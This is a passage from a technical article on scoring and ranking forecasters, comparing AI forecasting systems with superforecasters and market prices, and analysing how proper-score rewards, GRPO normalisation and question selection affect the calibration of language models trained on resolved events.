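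The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus quotes the correlations between each method's ranking and the true one, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute version of the Brier skill score | 0.78 |
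| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulation gives good reason to adjust scores, but its assumptions may not hold for real questions. Dominus checked 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that on questions where the market's Brier score was higher, the average forecaster's was higher by only about two-thirds as much. The adjustment subtracts the full difference, so it makes the average forecaster look too good on questions where the market scored poorly. The mix of questions can therefore affect a ranking. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' score relative to the market, which moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

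### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute used the adjusted scores to conclude in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. In a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. All four are well above the usual 0.05 threshold, but as with the Metaculus tournaments, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

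Cassi's system was also the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus puts its score relative to the market at −0.0220, against −0.0173 for the superforecasters. This lead of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty, since each score's 95% interval is more than 0.03 wide.

The institute itself listed the main weaknesses of its comparison. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which the institute considers more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. None of the newer systems answered the same questions as the superforecasters. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, yet they counted as much toward the superforecasters' overall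 score as 521 resolved dataset questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, has been the loudest critic. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to the company's method. It says about eight people forecast each question, compared with at least 16 for a small commercial order. It also argues that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, don't resemble the messy problems clients bring.

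The company has an obvious interest in the answer. Hatch, writing for the company in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, says it owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and is building AI forecasting tools. But the complaint about different questions is correct, and the institute agrees. Hatch proposes a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for everyone, which would settle more than any statistical adjustment could. The objection about teams is also fair, but it concerns how good superforecasters can be and doesn't refute the result for people working alone.

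Good Judgment's own evidence is weaker. Good Judgment praises its superforecasters for giving a 100% chance to an interest-rate cut in September 2025, when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut came, so 100% got the best possible score, but anyone who is always certain would have got the same. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. Democratic wins in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas account for about 80% of the superforecasters' net lead. All the races took place on one night, so someone who leaned towards the Democrats everywhere could have done well without knowing more about any one race.

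The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions asking for quantiles. On 19 November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July result as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans, although the institute's own wording was more cautious. A new round would update the human baseline, but it would allow a direct comparison only if people and AI systems answered the same questions.

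### What copying the price earns

ForecastBench shows entrants on its main leaderboard a market price for each market question, usually ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. The model repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions as of August 2026. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored about 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the price would have.

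The institute also ran its own basic models with and without the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, so most of their apparent skill came from the price. Their changes to the price made their answers worse on balance.

Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price entrants were shown, but the test used adjusted scores, which are measured against the newer price from the due date. On questions with both prices, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they saw. Systems that can search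 the web could have looked up the newer price.

Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the human benchmark since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had done well on largely the same questions.

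A forecaster that scores worse than the market may still know something useful. In the earlier appeals example, half the appeals have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance. If the market prices them all at 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.21. An AI that can tell the two groups apart but exaggerates the difference might forecast 1.0 and 0.2, for a worse expected score of 0.22. Averaging its forecasts with the market price gives 0.85 and 0.45, which improves the expected score to 0.1725. A client who already has the market price would therefore gain a lot from this AI. An AI that merely copied the market would rank higher, even though it would give that client no new information.

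An evaluator can test whether a forecaster adds information beyond the market price by checking whether combining its predictions with the price improves accuracy. Vaticinus Research ran this test across 25 ForecastBench rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It found that leading language models added almost nothing and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human data, though that estimate comes from few questions. The paper also reports that one common measure, the weight a model's forecast deserves when combined with the price, was too noisy to rank models. Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, because every score changes by the same amount.

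### Ranking by betting returns

Another way to test whether a model knows more than the market price is to bet on its forecasts, as Yang and colleagues do in their Prophet Arena benchmark. For each yes-or-no market, they bet an imaginary dollar on Yes or No, whichever has the higher expected payout according to the model's forecast. A contract that costs 60 cents pays a dollar if it wins, so a one-dollar bet pays $1.67 or nothing. The *average return* is the average payout per dollar bet, and anything below 1 is a loss.

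| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score and the best return of the five models, but it still lost nearly six cents per dollar. Grok 4 ranked second on Brier score but only fourth on return, which shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The models date from 2025 and three-quarters of the events were about sports, so the results are weak evidence about today's best systems.

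Average return and the Brier score differ because the bet depends only on which side of the price a forecast falls. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if correct costs 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No. Forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.95 both buy Yes and expect to get back $1.17 per dollar bet. A forecaster who says 0.58 buys No and expects 75 cents, but has a better expected Brier score than the one who says 0.95 (0.224 against 0.273, where lower is better). Average return can therefore reward a forecaster for being on the right side of the price, however overconfident the forecast is.

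Returns are also noisier, because a winning $1 bet on a 2-cent contract pays $50 and can outweigh dozens of losses. Claude Sonnet 4's return was 0.045 higher than Grok 4's, but its 95% interval extended 0.101 in each direction.

The proportional betting described earlier would penalise overconfidence, because it ranks forecasters who face the same odds by their log scores. But a prize for the richest trader would bring back the incentive to gamble. Witkowski and colleagues note that the organiser of a play-money market can avoid this by drawing the winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to their final balance. Doubling the balance then doubles the chance of winning, so traders do best by maximising their expected balance.

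## Training models on single outcomes

Developers can use scores to train a forecaster as well as to rank it. A developer asks a model to forecast events that have already resolved, then adjusts the model to repeat the forecasts that scored well. Each score still depends on one outcome, so in the running example a forecast of 0.95 beats a forecast of 0.7 in 70% of cases. Whether the model's forecasts end up near 0.7 or near certainty depends on how the developer uses the scores to adjust the model.

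### Learning from resolved events

The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer strengthens the behaviour that earned high *rewards*. For forecasting, it works like this:

1. Take a question that resolved after the model's original training data ended, along with news from before a cut-off date.
2. Have the model forecast the event several times. Each attempt consists of written reasoning and a final probability.
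3. Score each probability against the outcome.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. Make attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and three attempts end in forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better, the advantages are:

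| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.136 | +0.298 | −0.006 |
| 0.70 | +0.024 | +0.058 | +0.034 |
| 0.95 | +0.112 | −0.355 | −0.028 |

In seven cases out of ten, training pushes the model hardest towards 0.95. In the other three, it pushes the model away from 0.95 about three times as strongly, so over many such questions the model should settle near 0.7.

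Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions written from news articles, with four attempts per question and the log score as the reward. On 293 held-out Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 50%, to 0.179. Its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model improved the Brier score only to 0.239, and a model seven times larger scored 0.211.

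Those events had all resolved before training began. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version that generates roughly 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's reasoning, and updates the model once the events resolve.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Developers usually train models on maths and programming with a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never scores lower. As with accuracy, stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so in the running example "Yes, 70% sure" and "Yes, 95% sure" both earn 0.7 on average.

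Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states a confidence of p, the expected reward is

q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p = q, which gives an expected reward of q². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model should give its best answer and state its real confidence. In the running example, the expected reward is 0.49 for "Yes, 70% sure", 0.4275 for "Yes, 95% sure", and 0.09 for "No, 30% sure".

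Under the Brier version, a model can't raise its expected reward by replacing an honest attempt with an absurd answer given with zero confidence. The absurd answer is perfectly calibrated but earns 0, and an honest attempt never has an expected reward below 0. With log loss as the penalty, it can. If a model is 50% sure of its best answer, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, so it would do better to give the absurd answer with zero confidence. This is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that combining a reward for correctness with a calibration penalty works for any proper score that has suitable limits, which rules out the log score.

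They tested the Brier version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often lacked facts it needed.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

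The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had a Brier score of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming certainty every time and being wrong on 37% of the questions. Training a second model to judge the first model's answers cut the calibration error to 0.07, but on the other datasets the error fell only to 0.24.

Those questions all had fixed answers, so the model's uncertainty came from ignorance rather than chance. Chandak and colleagues tried the same rewards on open-ended questions about future events, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Rewarding accuracy alone again ruined calibration. But the model trained on Damani and colleagues' reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, so the reward did little to encourage the model to look for one.

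Chandak and colleagues therefore counted accuracy twice, which raises the expected reward for that answer to 0.11. The extra reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose with no loss in the Brier score. They compared the rewards on a validation set of only 207 questions, but the change in "Unknown" answers is probably too large to be luck.

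### Keeping only the best-scoring forecast

A developer can also skip reinforcement learning and train the model to copy good attempts. *Future-as-Label* describes a 2024 system by Danny Halawi and others that sampled several forecasts per question and used their Brier scores to choose which ones to copy.

Under any strictly proper score, the highest forecast scores best if the event happens and the lowest scores best if it doesn't, so a developer who keeps only the best-scoring forecast always keeps one of these extremes. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, the developer keeps 0.95 in 70% of cases and 0.5 in the other 30%, and never keeps the correct forecast. A model that learned to copy this selection would have an expected Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 it averaged before training.

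More attempts make the problem worse, because they produce more extreme forecasts to choose from. If the attempts range from 0.01 to 0.99, the copied forecasts are 0.99 in 70% of cases and 0.01 in 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.41. The average of many such forecasts would be 0.696, very close to the true probability, but anyone who asked the model once would get either 0.99 or 0.01.

This calculation assumes that nothing in the reasoning helps predict the outcome. In practice, the better-scoring attempts may also contain better reasoning, which is worth copying. A developer could limit the damage by discarding forecasts far from a market price, but the model would then never learn to disagree strongly with the market.

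Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by using the size of each advantage, whereas selection ignores how badly the losing forecasts did. In the table of advantages, the penalty of 0.355 for a 0.95 forecast that turns out wrong outweighs the more frequent gains of 0.112.

### How dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

A popular form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) loses some of the same information. It subtracts the group's average reward, as above, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the three forecasts, this gives:

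| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.33 | +1.10 | −0.60 |
| 0.70 | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| 0.95 | +1.09 | −1.32 | +0.37 |

The forecast of 0.95 now has the best average. Its rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for a miss more than the gain from a hit.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in two experiments that used the log score as the reward. The first had 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. A very simple model chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a trait of human cells, and each prediction was scored against a real laboratory result.

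| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts, and PPO trains a second model to estimate the average, but neither divides by the spread of the rewards. In the simulation, standard GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below 0.5. The share of correct calls hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the overconfidence.

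The gene result shows how standard GRPO performs at the end of training rather than the best it can do. The model's score on validation data began falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training it to see what it would converge to. Stopping earlier would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

Their explanation starts from the true advantage of a forecast p:

A(p) = q[r(p, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − q)[r(p, 0) − μ₀].

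Here r(p, 1) is the reward for p if the event happens, and μ₁ is the average reward of the model's current forecasts in that case. The terms with 0 are the same quantities for when the event doesn't happen. If the developer subtracts the group's average without dividing, the expected advantage is (G − 1)/G times A(p), where G is the number of attempts. With four attempts, every advantage shrinks by a quarter and nothing else changes. With the division, the expected advantage is approximately

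q[r(p, 1) − μ₁] ÷ (σ₁ + ε) + (1 − q)[r(p, 0) − μ₀] ÷ (σ₀ + ε),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of a group's rewards in the two cases, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

This has the same form as the true advantage, but with different weights on the two outcomes. Training therefore behaves as if the event had a different probability. It is easiest to see in terms of odds, the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No. Ignoring ε, the effective odds are

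[q ÷ (1 − q)] × (σ₀ ÷ σ₁).

Now suppose the model's forecasts are all close to some value p. A small change in a forecast changes its log score by 1/p times as much if the event happens, and by 1/(1 − p) times as much if it doesn't. The spreads σ₁ and σ₀ are in the same proportion, so σ₀ ÷ σ₁ is p ÷ (1 − p), the odds of the current forecast. This gives a simple rule:

effective odds ≈ true odds × current forecast's odds.

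If q is 0.7 and the model already says 0.7, both odds are 2.33. Their product is 5.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84, so training pulls a correct forecast towards 0.84. Once forecasts reach 0.84, the effective probability rises to 0.93, and once they reach 0.93, it rises to 0.97. Training also pulls a model that starts at 0.4 up past 0.7, because the effective odds exceed the current odds whenever the true probability is above 0.5. This matches the simulation, in which every category with a true probability above 0.5 ended at 0.99.

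Changing the score doesn't help. The Brier score's slopes, 2(1 − p) and 2p, have the same ratio, as do those of any other smooth, strictly proper score. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they repeated their calculation with a Brier reward.

The rule is an approximation that assumes large groups and forecasts that are close together but not identical, since ε dominates when the spread is almost zero. When forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no bias. The overconfidence begins once the model's forecasts shift toward one side.

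Ye and colleagues tested the division on real events while training their forecasting system, AlphaBet. Their questions often had several possible answers, so Brier scores range from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score with division | Without division | Unusable forecasts with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Each figure covers 3,188 forecasts, and unusable ones received the worst possible score. This penalty accounts for about half of the gap under the Brier reward but none of it under the log reward. Among forecasts usable in both versions, the division still made the scores significantly worse, mainly by worsening calibration, and did not significantly change accuracy. Ye and colleagues also prove that with several possible answers, the division can flatten a forecast or move probability between answers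 instead of sharpening it. In their runs, it made the model overconfident.

The remedy is to leave out the division. *Future-as-Label* and Chandak and colleagues' system both do so.

### Which proper score makes the best reward

All strictly proper scores reward the same honest forecast, but they can still train a model differently. The log score puts more weight than the Brier score on probabilities near 0 and 1, so more of the training signal from a limited set of questions comes from those probabilities.

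In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scores as rewards for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained one version with each reward on the same 7,076 news questions, using eight attempts per question and not dividing by the spread. They then tested each version on the 965 separate questions mentioned earlier.

| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
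| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Every reward improved the Brier score significantly. The choice among the first four made little difference, since their scores span only 0.0032, while training improved the score by about 0.02. Beta(8,8) did worst, which fits its weights, because they barely distinguish between forecasts far from 0.5. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so good forecasts were often well below 0.5.

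Always predicting the base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model did 9% better than that, and the version trained on the Brier score did 19% better.

The bias, information and noise model described earlier suggests where the improvements came from. Each figure is a percentage of the statistical model's estimate of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative figure means training made that part worse.

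| Reward | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For four of the five rewards, most of the gain came from less bias. The trained versions gave far more low probabilities than the original model, so much of what they learned may have been that most of these events don't happen. A developer can get some of that benefit without training by shifting every forecast down by the same amount.

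The other two columns matter because someone who can ask a model several times can average out noise, so a noisy model with more information may suit them better. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from training. It also improved the score of the model trained on the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.161, the best result in the study.

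As noted earlier, the log and Brier versions each did best on the score they were trained on. That pattern disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starts. The log versions then averaged 0.1651 on the Brier score, slightly better than the Brier versions' 0.1662, and their AUCs were identical. The log versions still had lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066) and less noise, while the Brier versions still did better on information.

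The other three rewards had only one training run each, so their ranking could easily change with more runs. The study also used one model, one dataset and one set of training settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which score performs best. For now, the results support using the log or Brier score but give little reason to prefer one over the other.

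### Training models to search for evidence

In those experiments, the developer gave the model its news articles. AlphaBet also trains its model, GLM-4.5-Air, to find them. The model searches a dated news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before forecasting, and it forecasts each event on several dates. Each forecast gets its own Brier reward, but all forecasts of an event are scored against the same outcome.

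After the system's model trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, its two Brier scores fell from 0.731 and 0.612 to the 0.626 and 0.528 given earlier. To find out how much of the gain on the first set came from better searching, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to several models that couldn't search. Every model's score was better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from being better at turning evidence into probabilities.

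Some of that gain didn't depend on evidence. Given only the question, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for equal probabilities, while the trained model scored 0.765. It had apparently learned to give less extreme probabilities when it had little information.

Training on several dates per event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Using several dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. However, the 3,965 forecasting tasks still relied on the outcomes of only 1,028 events, and an upset counted against every sensible forecast made before it.

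### Training agents to predict their own success

An AI agent that carries out long tasks can forecast whether it will succeed, so a person knows when to step in. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state this probability at every step of simulated household tasks. The reward included a Brier score against the final result. Unlike an election, a task can be repeated to give several outcomes, and the agent attempted each task six times during training.

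The average calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the exact reward, and the Brier score improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. Predicting 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of about 0.054.

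Training also made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, 56 to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training. It did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though in a second environment, a text adventure game, it showed some ability to do so in the first few steps.

Adding a small bonus to a proper score can make it reward inaccurate probabilities. To keep the agent from always saying 0 or 1, Hathidara added a bonus of 0.4p(1 − p) to one of the rewards, where p is the reported probability. The bonus is largest at p = 0.5. With it, the best report for a true probability q becomes (q + 0.2) ÷ 1.4, which is 18% when the true probability is 5.7%. The version trained with this bonus had a calibration error of 0.115, close to the gap of 0.127 that the formula predicts.

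Hathidara compared six rewards using recorded attempts at online shopping tasks. Their AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.88, and none was clearly best. Absolute error reached 0.84, but that doesn't make it a safe reward, because it encourages overconfidence, which AUC does not measure.

### Reducing the noise

A developer has several ways to reduce the influence of luck on training. Subtracting the group's average reward takes the least extra work, and it helps because every attempt at a question shares the same outcome. In the running example, the reward for saying 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.18, but its advantage among the three forecasts has one of only 0.015. For 0.95, the reduction is from 0.41 to 0.21, so subtraction removes a much smaller share of the luck from extreme forecasts. It adds no bias apart from shrinking every advantage by the same fraction, and RLOO avoids even that.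 In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, all three methods that subtracted an average without dividing gave well-calibrated models, though they didn't test a version without any subtraction.

More questions reduce noise without adding bias if the questions are sound. Chandak and colleagues found that a small Llama model kept improving as they added training questions, up to about 52,000. They had selected these from 745,000 automatically written questions, discarding 93%. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse, probably because many of them gave away the answer. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions beat one trained on 30,000 questions filtered only for leaked answers.

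Chandak and colleagues point out that bad reasoning has an even chance of producing the right answer to a yes-or-no question, so training often rewards it. Lucky guesses are rarer on open-ended questions. But training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no Metaculus questions, so they trained on both kinds.

Training could use a market price as the target instead of the outcome. This removes the luck of the outcome, as ForecastBench's original scoring of unresolved questions did, but the model also learns the market's mistakes. If the market prices a certain kind of event at 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7, the price is off by 0.1 on every question. The average of n independent outcomes is typically off by √(0.21 ÷ n), which is smaller than 0.1 once n exceeds 21. If the price is off by only 0.02, the average outcome becomes more accurate after 525 questions.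 Prices are therefore better targets for rare kinds of question with active markets, while outcomes are better for common ones.

None of the training experiments described here tested market prices as targets. Bereket and Leskovec discuss training on estimated probabilities in general, and object that good estimates may not exist and that the model has less chance to improve on them. A developer could also train on the average of the price and the outcome, which halves the price's bias and reduces the variance due to luck by three quarters.

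Finally, a developer can limit how often the model sees each question. On repeated passes, a model may start to recognise individual questions and memorise their outcomes, since a forecast of 0 or 1 that matches the outcome scores best. A single pass prevents this, but it may change the model too little, leaving any overconfidence it already had. *Future-as-Label* used exactly one pass, and Turtel and colleagues' comparison of rewards used slightly less than one.

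Neither study tested whether more passes would do harm. In AlphaBet, the version with one date per event repeated its tasks almost four times as often for the same amount of training and did worse, but it also had less variety to learn from. Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment suggests that repetition isn't always a problem. Training made 16 passes through roughly 6,000 questions, and the methods without the division still gave well-calibrated forecasts for genes the model hadn't seen.
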